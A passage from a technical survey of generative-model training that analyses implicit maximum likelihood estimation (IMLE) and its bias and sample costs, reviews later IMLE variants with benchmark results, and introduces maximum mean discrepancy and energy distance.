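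This argument fails even for a perfect model. Suppose the data and the model both follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions. The log-density at a random data point has a standard deviation of about 7.1, and a difference of that size changes the density by a factor of about 1,200. But the coefficients depend on the density raised to the power 2/d, or 0.02, so they differ by only 15%. So when m is large enough for the approximation to hold, plain IMLE is close to the weighted version in high dimensions, even though the densities are far from equal.

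### Unlimited data and capacity

The same approximation shows what IMLE would learn with unlimited data and a generator that can produce any distribution. The loss becomes proportional to

∫ p(x) q(x)^(−2/d) dx,

where p is the density of the data and q has to integrate to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) equal to a constant gives p(x) q(x)^(−2/d − 1) = constant, so

q(x) ∝ p(x)^(d/(d+2)).

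The previous section stated this power without the derivation. Because it is below 1, it flattens the distribution. In one dimension, a region eight times as dense as another in the data is only twice as dense in the model. If the data are Gaussian, the model is also Gaussian, with its variance multiplied by 1 + 2/d:

| Dimension | Power of the data density | Variance of the model for Gaussian data of variance 1 |
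|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

More data cannot correct the error, so plain IMLE isn't consistent in the statistical sense, even with an unlimited number of samples.

There is a closely related result in quantisation, the study of how well a finite set of points can represent a distribution. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky (2026), in *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions*, recall Zador's theorem: if we place m points to minimise the average squared distance from a random x to the nearest point, their density becomes proportional to p^(d/(d+2)) as m grows. Zador's theorem concerns points chosen jointly, while IMLE draws its samples independently, so we rely on the short calculation above for the exponent in the independent case. *The power of random information for numerical approximation and integration* (2022)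 credits Cohort and Yukich with precise limit theorems for random points, which built on Zador's work.

*Optimal Quantization via Dynamics* (2018) cites a related result by Graf and Luschgy that points drawn at random from the target distribution are asymptotically optimal only if the target is uniform. The power d/(d+2) leaves only uniform densities unchanged.

### How many samples high dimensions need

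IMLE would be almost correct in 100 dimensions, as the table suggests, only with enough samples to put one very close to every data point. The number needed grows faster than exponentially with the dimension.

Pronzato and Zhigljavsky study this problem using a "random quantiser", a set of points drawn independently from one distribution. They look for the distribution that minimises the expected distance from a random target point to the nearest point in the set. With squared distance, this expected distance is the IMLE loss with unlimited data. The loss is convex in the distribution, so a generator that could change its distribution freely would have no bad local minima.

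An earlier paper, Pronzato and Zhigljavsky (2026), *Non-asymptotic quantisation of spherically symmetric distributions*, has a case simple enough to solve by hand. The data are uniform on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, and the model is uniform on a sphere of radius a. The expected squared distance is

(1 − a)² + 4a/(m + 1),

which is lowest at a = (m − 1)/(m + 1). The best radius is 0 for one sample, 0.33 for two, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for 100. The correct model, with a = 1, is never the best for any finite m.

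In higher dimensions the shrinkage persists until m is much larger. Suppose the data concentrate near a sphere of radius r, as Gaussian data do when d is large. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky show that if m grows more slowly than exponentially in d, the ratio of the model's best radius to r goes to zero. If m = λ^d, the best radius tends to r√(1 − 1/λ²). By this formula, reaching 90% of the true radius takes about 16 million samples in 20 dimensions and about 10³⁶ in 100. If the data filled all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the best radius with 250,000 samples would be less than a tenth of the true radius. Real images vary in far fewer directions, which makes the problem less severe but doesn't remove it.

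The model can also have the wrong shape. For Gaussian data and moderate m, a model spread evenly over a sphere has a lower loss than any Gaussian centred at the same point. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky found by computation that this holds up to roughly 2.81 × 2.08^d points, or about 4,300 in 10 dimensions and 6.5 million in 20.

IMLE's optimum is therefore too broad with few dimensions and many samples, and too narrow with many dimensions and a computationally feasible number of samples.

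### Using the logarithm of the distance

In the large-m limit, a small change to the loss would remove the need for coefficients. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest sample. The quantity m κ r^d q(x) then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the density, and the average of its logarithm is −0.577 (minus Euler's constant). Rearranging gives

d E[log r] ≈ −log q(x) − log(mκ) − 0.577.

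The last two terms don't depend on the model, so minimising the sum of the expected log-distances is the same as maximising the log-likelihood, in any dimension and without knowing θ*. The Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator uses the same relation to estimate the entropy of a distribution from nearest-neighbour distances.

Taking the logarithm works because the gradient of log r² is the gradient of r² divided by r², so a data point far from every sample no longer dominates the update. In the large-m limit, the theorem's coefficients are also inversely proportional to the expected squared distances at θ*. The logarithm therefore applies nearly the same correction during training, using the current distances.

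For a fixed m, however, a model can make the log loss arbitrarily low by collapsing onto one data point and dropping the other. Take the data −2 and 2 again, and the model N(2, s²). As s shrinks, the log-distance from 2 to its nearest sample goes to minus infinity, while the log-distance from −2 stays near log 4. The total therefore has no lower bound, even though the model's likelihood goes to zero. The squared distance avoids this problem because being very close to one data point cannot make up for being far from another.

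### The weaker claim

A common objection to maximum likelihood is that it leads to poor samples, because a model with limited capacity has to spread probability over the gaps between modes. Li and Malik reply in the IMLE paper that this trade-off assumes a fixed capacity, and that a larger model trained by maximum likelihood could both produce good samples and cover all the modes. This is a fair defence of maximum likelihood, but it supports IMLE only to the extent that the two methods agree.

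In a later paper, *Diverse Image Synthesis from Semantic Layouts via Conditional IMLE*, Li, Zhang and Malik (2018) make the weaker claim that IMLE maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood "under mild conditions". They conclude that it approximately maximises likelihood and so cannot collapse modes.

A bound of this kind follows from the first five steps of the proof. Since Rᵢ(θ) is at least Ψ(q_θ(xᵢ)) and Ψ is decreasing, the density at xᵢ is at least Ψ⁻¹(Rᵢ(θ)). This lower bound rises as the expected distance Rᵢ(θ) shrinks.

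The conditions are still restrictive. If the variance is free, the expected distance gives no lower bound on the density, as N(0.1, 0.0001) showed for a data point at 0. Even a valid lower bound doesn't rule out collapse, because the model that maximises it can have a much lower likelihood than the best model. For example, the bound is exact for fixed-variance Gaussians with a single sample, but each of these models has only one mode. Whether IMLE covers the modes of real data depends on m and the generator, so its link to maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee coverage.

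### Learning by teaching

Other methods pursue forward KL without relying on nearest samples. Xu, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Implicit Generative Models By Teaching Density Estimators*, add a second model whose density has a usable formula. This density estimator learns from generated samples by maximum likelihood. The generator's task is to produce samples from which the estimator learns to give real data a high likelihood:

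max over θ of E[log e_θ(x)], with x a real example,

where e_θ is the density of the estimator after training on samples from T_θ. If the estimator can represent any distribution, it learns the generator's own density, and the objective becomes E[log q_θ(x)]. The generator then minimises forward KL. If its samples contain no dogs, the estimator never learns about dogs and gives real photographs of them a very low likelihood.

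This differs from training an f-GAN towards forward KL, which estimates the divergence as an average over generated samples. If a model produces only cats when half of the data are dogs, every sample has p/q = ½, and the average of (p/q) log(p/q) is ½ log ½ = −0.35, although the true divergence is infinite. Xu and colleagues evaluate the likelihood on real examples, which include the dogs that the model misses.

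The generator's gradient is hard to compute because changing a generated sample affects the objective only through what the estimator learns from it. Computing the gradient therefore requires differentiating through the estimator's training. Xu and colleagues do this by unrolling a few training steps, the same technique that Metz and colleagues used to account for the discriminator's updates when training a GAN's generator. Unrolling only a few steps can make the gradient too small. Suppose the estimator is N(φ, 1), with φ its only parameter. Each gradient step of size 0.1 moves φ a tenth of the way towards the mean of the generated samples. After five steps, a small shift in that mean has moved φ by 41% of the amount that full training would, so the generator's gradient has the right direction but less than half the correct size.

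In practice the estimator is also limited. Xu and colleagues show that if it belongs to an exponential family (which includes the Gaussians), the generator only has to match the averages that the family can represent. For N(φ, 1), the only such average is the mean. If the data come from two equally likely Gaussians centered at −3 and 3, a generator that always outputs 0 would therefore meet this requirement perfectly.

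A weak estimator can still be useful alongside a discriminator. Xu and colleagues trained an equal mixture of two Gaussians with learnable means on these data, starting with both means near −3. With GAN training alone, the model stayed collapsed. Adding the N(φ, 1) estimator pulled the overall mean towards 0, and the model then found both modes. The discriminator supplied the detail that the estimator lacked, but combining them brings back the adversarial training that IMLE avoids.

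### The semi-implicit generator

In *Semi-Implicit Generative Model*, Yin and Zhou (2019) get a likelihood by adding noise to the generator's output. For images, the model draws a latent code z, computes T(z), and returns a sample from a Gaussian centred on T(z) with variance σ² in every direction. The model's density at x is the average of these Gaussian densities over all latent codes. It is positive everywhere, even when the latent code has far fewer dimensions than the data.

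Training approximates the average with M random codes and minimises

H_M = −E[log (1/M) Σⱼ N(x; T(zⱼ), σ²I)],

where N(x; T(zⱼ), σ²I) is the Gaussian density at x, and the outer average is over real examples and codes. Yin and Zhou prove that H_M is never below the true cross-entropy (the average of −log q over the data), never increases with M, and converges to the cross-entropy as M grows. The proof views the average over a large pool as an average over all of its smaller subsets. Because the logarithm is concave, taking it after averaging the subsets gives at least as large a value as taking it before.

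Minimising the limit is exactly maximum likelihood for the noisy model. With small M the method has the same weakness as IMLE. Suppose the data are −2 and 2 and σ = 0.5. One generator always outputs 0, and another outputs −2 or 2 with equal probability. Leaving out a constant that both share, their losses are:

| M | Always 0 | −2 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.56 |
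| 10 | 8 | 0.78 |

The second generator is much better under the true likelihood, where its loss is log 2, or 0.69. But with one or two samples, the risk that they all land on the wrong side outweighs the benefit of covering both points. Yin and Zhou prove that for M = 1 the best generator always collapses to a single output.

The sum in H_M is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the nearest sample. This gives a lower bound that links the method to IMLE:

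E[log-density of the noisy model at x] ≥ −E[minⱼ ‖x − T(zⱼ)‖²]/(2σ²) − log M − (d/2) log(2πσ²),

where both averages include the choice of a real example. For fixed σ and M, only the first term on the right depends on the generator, and it is the IMLE loss with a minus sign and a constant factor. IMLE therefore does maximise a lower bound on a log-likelihood, for any generator and any number of samples. The likelihood is that of the generator with noise added, and the bound can be very loose. As σ shrinks with M fixed, H_M itself approaches the IMLE loss, up to scaling and a constant. As M grows with σ fixed, it approaches maximum likelihood.

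Yin and Zhou also analysed how samples are divided among separate modes, under the simplifying assumption that the generator can choose how many go to each. With two modes that make up 80% and 20% of the data, their formula gives the more common mode 97% of the samples if the modes are 3σ apart and 80.1% if they are 6σ apart. When m is large and the modes have no internal variation, plain IMLE has the opposite bias and moves the shares towards equality.

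On a grid of 25 Gaussians in two dimensions, with the same generator network for every method, they measured:

| Method | Modes found | Samples close to a mode |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-implicit generator | 25 | 91% |
| Variational autoencoder | 25 | 83% |
| Unrolled GAN | 6.2 ± 8.6 | 42% |
| Standard GAN | 4.0 ± 3.1 | 36% |

The method also produced good handwritten digits, but on CelebA faces with M = 100 it blended modes. Yin and Zhou suspected that M has to grow with the complexity of the data, so for faces and other complex images they used H_M as an extra term in GAN training. On Stacked MNIST, this term raised the average number of digit combinations generated by a medium-sized GAN from 812 to 969 out of 1,000. With their smallest network, the average rose from 21 to 279, but results varied greatly between runs.

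## Later versions of IMLE

Plain IMLE often produces poor images and learns slowly. Since 2018, researchers, mostly in Ke Li's group, have revised it several times. Each revision changes one part of the training, such as the distance, the pool of samples or the loss, to fix a particular weakness.

### GLANN: matching codes instead of pixels

IMLE produces blurry images when it compares pixels, according to Hoshen and Malik (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Image Synthesis with Generative Latent Nearest Neighbors*. Their method, GLANN, moves the matching into a space of short learned codes. It has two stages:

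1. Train a generator G together with one code zᵢ for each training image xᵢ, so that G(zᵢ) looks like xᵢ. Every code has length 1, and the loss compares features from a pretrained image classifier.
2. Keep the codes fixed and train a small network T with IMLE, so that each zᵢ has some T(e) nearby, where e is random noise.

A new image is then G(T(e)). The first stage comes from an earlier method, GLO, which had no good way to sample new codes. Bojanowski and colleagues, who introduced it, suggested fitting a Gaussian to the training codes. For faces at 256 × 256 pixels, each GLANN code has 256 numbers, while each image has 196,608 pixel values, so searching over codes takes much less computation than searching over images.

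Hoshen and Malik compared the two ways of sampling codes by FID:

| Dataset | GLO with a fitted Gaussian | GLANN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 49.6 | 8.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.7 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.4 | 46.5 |
| CelebA faces | 52.4 | 46.3 |

IMLE clearly models the codes better than a Gaussian does. The table doesn't show that GLANN beats plain IMLE, for which Hoshen and Malik give only example images. One weakness of GLANN is that G trains only on the codes of the training images, so the quality of a new image depends on how well G handles the codes in between. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, some of the images between two random samples were poor.

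### Conditional IMLE: a pool for each input

Many tasks have several acceptable outputs for each input, but the data contain only one. For example, a small, blurry photograph of a parrot is compatible with many sharp ones, but the training set has only the original. Ordinary regression learns the average of the possibilities. Li and colleagues argue that a conditional GAN pushes every sample for an input towards the one known output, so the generator learns to ignore the noise.

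Conditional IMLE gives the generator the input x as well as the noise z, and minimises

E[ Σᵢ minⱼ d(T(xᵢ, zᵢⱼ), yᵢ) ],

where yᵢ is the known output for xᵢ, d is a distance and j runs over m samples. Each input has its own pool, because samples for different inputs come from different distributions. Only the nearest sample moves towards yᵢ, which leaves the others free to represent alternatives.

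Nothing in the data for that input shows what the alternatives should be. Peng and Li (2020), in *Generating Unobserved Alternatives*, explain that the model has to learn them from similar inputs with different outputs. If some grey parrots in the training set have red originals and others have blue ones, the model can learn to offer both colours. If no apple in the training set is green, it won't produce green apples. (Whether the alternatives appear with the right frequencies is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

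Li and colleagues tested two additions to conditional IMLE on a model that turns scene layouts into street scenes. They trained it on 12,403 images from a video game, with ten samples per input. They measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between two outputs for the same layout:

| Version | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.19 |
| Without extra weight on rare colours | 0.17 |
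| Without the noise encoder | 0.10 |

The noise encoder is a small network that confines the noise to a low-dimensional surface. The raw noise has ten values at each of 256 × 512 positions, or about 1.3 million numbers. With only ten random draws from such a large space, the nearest sample is probably not much nearer than the rest, so training on it does little to help the generator learn how to use the noise.

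The conditional form also suits robot control. A human demonstrator might steer around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a policy that averages the two paths would hit it. Vashist and Li point to two applications. IMLE Policy (2025) learns to control robots from camera images. The other is a 2026 method for real-time model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short trajectory, carries out the beginning and plans again. Speed matters for this kind of control. If a network pass takes 10 milliseconds, a planner that needs 50 passes can replan twice a second, while a one-pass planner can replan 100 times a second.

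### CHIMLE: searching one resolution at a time

Conditional IMLE needs a large pool to find a sample close to the target, but only the nearest sample affects the gradient. Peng, Moazeni and Li (2022), in *CHIMLE*, therefore search for a good latent code without generating a large pool. Their generator doubles the resolution in stages, and each stage receives its own part of the code and outputs an image. For each training pair, the search works as follows:

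1. Draw m candidates for the first part of the code, generate the lowest-resolution outputs, and keep the candidate whose output is closest to a shrunken copy of the target.
2. Fix that part, draw m candidates for the second part, and compare outputs at the next resolution.
3. Continue up to full resolution.

With four stages and ten candidates at each, the search generates only 40 outputs, most of them small. If the distance were a sum of separate terms, one for each part of the code, the search would find the best of all 10,000 combinations. In practice the parts interact, so an early choice can rule out the best combination.

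Peng and colleagues removed the components of the search one at a time and measured FID on two tasks, enlarging photographs 16 times in each direction and restoring heavily compressed ones:

| Version | Enlarging | Restoring |
|---|---|---|
| CHIMLE | 16.0 | 73.7 |
| Without building the code stage by stage | 17.1 | 81.2 |
| Also without judging parts by their own outputs | 18.5 | 88.0 |
| Also without dividing the code | 21.1 | 101.4 |
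| Earlier conditional IMLE model | 28.4 | 101.7 |

The search accounts for almost all of the improvement over the earlier model in restoring photographs, and for 5.1 of the 12.4 points in enlarging them. The rest of the gain in enlargement presumably comes from the new network and its loss at every resolution. Across four tasks, CHIMLE's FID was 36.9% lower on average. Peng and Li had used the same kind of search in 2020 and lowered FID from 27.3 to 16.8 on a similar enlargement task, but they changed the network and the loss at the same time.

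### Adaptive IMLE: a threshold for each image

Plain IMLE treats all training images alike, although some are much harder to reproduce than others. The generator may have nearly learned a portrait against a white wall when it has barely begun to learn one with a patterned background. If every image gets a new match on the same schedule, the generator spends many steps on the first portrait's match after learning it, while the second portrait's match may change before the generator has learned it.

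*Adaptive IMLE for Few-shot Pretraining-free Generative Modelling* (Aghabozorgi, Peng and Li, 2023) surrounds each training image with a neighbourhood of its own size and shrinks these neighbourhoods during training. The neighbourhood around an easy image can shrink even if the model has not yet reached the current target for a hard one. The paper also has a theoretical motive. Li and Malik's guarantee for plain IMLE requires equal density at every training image, which is unlikely if some images are much harder to fit.

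Adaptive IMLE is meant for "few-shot" training on very small datasets, often of about 100 images. With so few images, a large pool is practical, and Aghabozorgi and colleagues keep it at around 10,000 samples.

### RS-IMLE: training on more typical codes

Large pools cause another problem, which Vashist, Peng and Li (2024), in *Rejection Sampling IMLE*, set out to fix. The codes that IMLE selects for training differ from the codes that people draw when they use the generator. The mismatch arises in three steps:

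1. Each round draws m random codes, but training uses only those whose samples are nearest to some training image. With 100 images and a pool of 10,000, that is at most 1% of the codes.
2. The gradient steps improve the output at the selected codes. Output at other codes changes only because all codes share the same network weights.
3. At inference, the user draws one code at random and keeps whatever comes out. Most such codes are unlike the selected ones.

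Suppose the training data are −2 and 2, the noise z is a standard normal number, and the generator currently returns z. With a pool of 100 samples, the nearest sample to 2 is typically within about 0.1, so training uses values of z close to 2 and −2. Values between −1 and 1 make up 68% of random draws, but the chance that IMLE selects one in a given round is less than one in ten million. The generator can therefore reach a tiny loss while most of its output is far from the data. A larger pool makes this mismatch between selected and random values worse, and so should a more efficient search such as CHIMLE's.

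RS-IMLE rejects every candidate whose sample is closer than a threshold ε to some training image, then matches as usual among the rest. With ε = 1 in the example, it rejects codes between 1 and 3 and between −3 and −1. The match for 2 is almost always a code just below 1, and training pulls the output at that code towards 2. Once this output is within the threshold, RS-IMLE rejects that code too and selects one nearer to 0, so over many rounds it also selects the codes in the middle.

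Rejection also penalizes bad samples more than plain IMLE does, because it removes the good ones before selection. But if a generated face is realistic but new, and further than ε from every training face, RS-IMLE can select it and pull it towards a training image. The choice of ε therefore affects how much the generator can depart from its data.

Vashist and colleagues justify the change with a condition on distances. The nearest of m candidates should be as far from a training image as the nearest of k samples from an ideal distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that one ideal sample lies within distance t of the image, and G(t) the same probability for a candidate. The condition is then

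(1 − G(t))^m = (1 − F(t))^k.

If m is ten times k and F(t) is 10%, G(t) has to be about 1%, so candidates should land close to the image only a tenth as often as ideal samples do. Rejection achieves this only crudely, because it removes all candidates within ε and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues collected results on nine datasets of 64 to 389 images. The average FID was 45.4 for Adaptive IMLE and 24.8 for RS-IMLE. Average recall rose from 0.64 to 0.87, while precision was 0.97 for both. Their rerun of RS-IMLE had nearly the same average FID, 25.2, but its scores on individual datasets differed widely from the published ones. On dogs the rerun had an FID of 47.0 against the published 23.1, and on anime faces 24.8 against 35.8. The overall improvement over Adaptive IMLE looks reliable, but the results for single datasets are much less so.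 The comparison has no figures for plain IMLE.

### ROMS-IMLE: a loss at every resolution

Vashist and Li went back to plain IMLE, without rejection, and changed only the loss. Their generator is a stack of blocks, each working at a higher resolution than the one before. Plain IMLE compares only the final image with its target, so the early blocks learn through gradients that have passed back through all the later ones. Their method, ROMS-IMLE, adds a small output layer to each block and compares each block's image with the target shrunk to the same resolution. The training loss is the average of the losses at all resolutions. Unlike CHIMLE, ROMS-IMLE still chooses each match by comparing full-size images.

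The idea came from diffusion models. One can regard a diffusion model's sampling process as a single very deep network in which each denoising step is a stage with its own training target. Vashist and Li suggest that these targets, rather than the many sampling steps, explain the quality of diffusion models. Their experiments show that such targets help IMLE but don't test this explanation of diffusion.

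The second change deals with the chance bad matches that dominate the gradient of the squared distance. ROMS-IMLE replaces that distance with the Geman-McClure loss, whose simplest form is r²/(1 + r²) for an error r. Its slope rises at first and then falls towards zero:

| Error r | Slope of r² | Slope of r²/(1 + r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.002 |

Under the squared loss, a bad match with an error of 10 produces a gradient 100 times as large as a good match with an error of 0.1, but under the Geman-McClure loss its gradient is about a hundredth as large.

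Vashist and Li tested both changes on about 1,000 photographs from the Oxford Flowers dataset. All versions had essentially the same network and trained for 3,900 passes through the data. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Training loss | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IMLE | 62.6 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Loss at every resolution | 31.2 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| The same with Cauchy loss | 19.8 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
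| The same with pseudo-Huber loss | 16.5 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| The same with Geman-McClure loss | 13.9 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The extra output layers add only about 4,000 parameters, so the gain can't come from added capacity. The full method reached plain IMLE's final FID after about 800 passes. Vashist and Li didn't try a robust loss without also applying the loss at every resolution, so the effect of a robust loss on plain IMLE is unknown.

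In principle, a robust loss could weaken IMLE's coverage. A training image can be far from every sample because of an unlucky draw or because the generator has dropped that part of the data, and the loss gives little weight to either case. Recall didn't fall in this experiment, though. The Cauchy loss, log(1 + r²), also resembles the logarithm of the distance, which agrees with maximum likelihood when the pool is very large. Unlike the plain logarithm, it can't fall below zero, so fitting one mode perfectly can't offset the penalty for dropping another.

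With more samples per training image, FID on the same dataset was lower throughout training:

| Passes through the data | 2 samples | 4 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 66.4 |
| 1,500 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 26.8 |
| 2,500 | 26.6 | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| 3,500 | 23.6 | 14.9 | 13.4 |

But more samples also make each pass take more computation. If training on an image takes three times as much computation as generating a sample, and we ignore the search, a pass with two, four or ten samples takes 5, 7 or 13 units per training image, where one unit is the computation needed to generate a sample. After 17,500 units, the run with two samples reaches an FID of 23.6 and the run with four reaches 18.9. The run with ten has used 19,500 units when it reaches 26.8. Four samples are therefore the best of the three choices for this amount of computation.

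Vashist and Li's ImageNet result depends partly on a filter. Their generator works in the compressed space of a pretrained autoencoder, and some of its outputs decode into damaged images. To find these, they encode and decode each generated image again and measure how much it changes. Discarding the roughly 5% that change most lowers FID from 4.16 to 2.56, with little effect on precision or recall. The generator still runs only once per image, but the filter adds an extra pass through the autoencoder.

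### A recursive network for style codes

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept the training the same and changed the mapper, the part of the generator that turns noise into a style code. As in StyleGAN, this code controls every layer of the decoder, so small errors in it can cause visible faults. They replaced the eight-layer mapper of earlier IMLE models, which computes the style code in a single pass, with a small block f that runs repeatedly.

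The new mapper turns the noise into a set of vectors Z₀ and keeps two working states, A and B, which start from fixed values. Each refinement step does the following:

1. Update A to f(A, B + Z₀), once or several times.
2. Update B to f(B, A).

After the last step, a layer converts B into the style code. With 16 steps and one update of A in each, f runs 32 times, but the number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of steps. To save memory, training computes gradients only through the last step.

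They trained RS-IMLE with both mappers and kept everything else the same:

| Data | Mapper | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Eight-layer | 5.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Recursive | 3.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Eight-layer | 15.43 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | Recursive | 10.67 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Nine small datasets (average) | Eight-layer | 25.2 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
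| Nine small datasets (average) | Recursive | 13.9 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

The recursive mapper improves all three measures on the two larger datasets. On the nine small ones it nearly halves FID but lowers recall on seven, although Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues say that recall improved there too. They regard recall as unreliable for such small datasets, which is fair, but that applies equally to the eight-layer mapper's high recall. A version of the block that uses attention lowered recall less, to 0.88 on average, and had an FID of 18.1.

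The best evidence that the gain comes from recursion, rather than just from more computation, is from a GAN, StyleGAN2, trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing its two-layer mapper with an ordinary 32-layer one raised FID from 3.88 to 4.32, while the recursive mapper lowered it to 3.55 with less than a tenth of the 32-layer mapper's parameters. There was no such test with IMLE, so part of the improvement in the table may still come from the greater depth.

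Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that early steps determine the composition and later ones refine texture and colour. Their results give this little support. A CIFAR-10 model trained with 16 steps had an FID of 3.97 when sampled with all 16, 4.04 with only eight, and 3.94 with 32. If the second half of the steps were responsible for texture and colour, leaving them out should raise the FID more.

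### The remaining costs

Training still takes a lot of compute. Using four H100 graphics processors, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues needed about two weeks for CIFAR-10, with either mapper, and about three weeks for CelebA-HQ. StyleGAN2 took about a day on one H100 for CIFAR-10.

The search scales worse than any other step. With five samples per training image, comparing every image with every sample takes 5n² comparisons for n images, so doubling the dataset quadruples the work. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, which means 6.4 million samples and about 8 trillion comparisons per round. If the images have class labels, the search can be limited to comparing each image with samples from its own class. Assuming ImageNet's 1,000 classes are about equally large, this reduces the number to about 8 billion.

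## Kernel and energy distances

IMLE compares each training example only with its nearest sample. The other samples don't affect the loss, so the model can generate some modes too often and others too rarely. A kernel distance compares every sample with every training example and every other sample. It doesn't need a density, a nearest-neighbour search or a discriminator network.

### A critic with a formula

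Many distances between distributions have the same form. Choose a set of functions f, called critics, and find the one whose average differs most between real data x and generated data y:

d(p, q) = max over f of ( E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] ).

A distance of this form is called an integral probability metric. One example is the neural net distance of Arora and colleagues, in which the critic can be any network of a given size. Finding the best critic requires training a network, just as a GAN trains its discriminator.

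Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a set of critics for which the best one has a formula. Describe each data point by a list of features φ(x), possibly an infinite one, and allow the critics f(x) = w · φ(x), where the weight vector w has length at most 1. The difference in averages is then w · (E[φ(x)] − E[φ(y)]). It is largest when w points in the same direction as the vector in brackets, so

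MMD(p, q) = ‖E[φ(x)] − E[φ(y)]‖.

Squaring this and multiplying out leaves only products of the form φ(x) · φ(y). This product is the kernel k(x, y), a measure of how similar two points are. If x′ and y′ are second, independent draws,

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(x, x′)].

A generator reduces MMD² by making its samples more similar to the data (the middle term) and less similar to each other (the first term). The last term doesn't depend on the generator. A common choice of k is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2ℓ²)), where the bandwidth ℓ sets how close two points must be to count as similar. Its feature list is infinite, but MMD² can be computed from k alone.

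Up to scale, the best critic is f(y) = E[k(x, y)] − E[k(y, y′)], and gradient descent on MMD² moves each sample uphill on it. This critic changes as soon as the generator does. For this reason, *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* (Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed replacing the GAN's adversary with MMD. In the two-number example where a GAN's parameters circle forever, every real example is 0 and every generated one is θ. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is 2 − 2exp(−θ²/(2ℓ²)), and gradient descent with small steps moves θ straight to 0.

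### Energy distance

Taking k(x, y) = −‖x − y‖ gives the energy distance:

2E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

Statisticians developed the energy distance separately from MMD, and Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012) proved in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that it is a case of squared MMD. Adding ‖x − x₀‖ + ‖y − x₀‖ to −‖x − y‖, for some fixed point x₀, gives an inner product of feature vectors, up to a factor of 2, and the added terms cancel in the three-term formula. They are needed because −‖x − y‖ alone would give every feature vector length zero.

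Suppose the data take the values 0 and 10 equally often, and the generator always outputs 0. On average, a real and a generated point are 5 apart, two generated points are 0 apart, and two real points are 5 apart. The energy distance is 2·5 − 0 − 5 = 5. For a generator that matches the data, all three averages are 5, so the energy distance is 2·5 − 5 − 5 = 0.

The table compares energy distance with the IMLE loss on the same data, treating the four samples as the generator's whole output:

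| Samples | IMLE loss | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 9, 10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.5, 1, 9, 30 | 1.25 | 2.94 |
| 0.5, 1, 9, 3,000 | 1.25 | 374 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 5 |

Both losses penalise the collapsed generator in the last row, but only the energy distance depends on how far away the stray sample is. The energy distance is also lowest when the generator matches the data's proportions. If the data put a share p₁ on the point 0 and the generator puts a share q₁ there, the distance is 20(p₁ − q₁)².

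When each input has only one observed outcome, a related formula, the energy score, can train a conditional model, as the next section explains.

### Leaving a collapsed state

Sun and colleagues showed that the classic GAN loss traps two generated points that share one real point. MMD behaves differently. Let the real points be a and b, keep one generated point at a, and let the other be at y. The generated point at a cancels the real point there, which leaves

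MMD² = ½(1 − k(b, y))

for any kernel with k(x, x) = 1. The energy distance is ½‖b − y‖. As y moves in a straight line from a to b, neither quantity ever rises, as long as the kernel falls with distance.

The path can still be almost flat. If a and b are ten bandwidths apart and the kernel is Gaussian, 1 − k(b, y) equals 1 to 21 decimal places at the start, so the sample at a is barely pulled towards b. In a real generator, the same weights also produce all the samples. Briol, Barp and colleagues (2019) note in *Statistical Inference for Generative Models with Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that minimising MMD over a model's parameters is generally not a convex problem.

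### Estimating it from samples

With n real examples xᵢ and m samples yⱼ, the standard estimate of MMD² is

1/(m(m − 1)) Σ k(yⱼ, yⱼ′) − 2/(mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ′),

where the first and last sums leave out pairs of a point with itself. The estimate is unbiased: its average over random draws is exactly MMD². It can therefore be negative when the two distributions are close.

Including the self-pairs weakens the repulsion, multiplying it by 1 − 1/m. If 80% of the data are at 0 and 20% at 10, the unbiased estimate leads the generator to put 20% of its output at 10 for any batch size above one. With self-pairs included, the best share is 17% for batches of ten samples, 10% for batches of four, and zero for batches of two. Small batches can therefore cause mode dropping, even though the distance itself is lowest when the generator matches the data.

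### The guarantees

MMD can be zero for two different distributions if the kernel is too simple. For example, the kernel −‖x − y‖² compares only the means, so a generator that always outputs 5 gets 2·25 − 0 − 50 = 0 on the data 0 and 10. A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when p = q. The Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖/ℓ), are both characteristic. The energy distance also separates any two different distributions if both have finite means.

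MMD also works with finite data, where Jensen-Shannon divergence is stuck at log 2. The average feature vector of n independent examples is an ordinary average, so its expected squared error is a variance divided by n:

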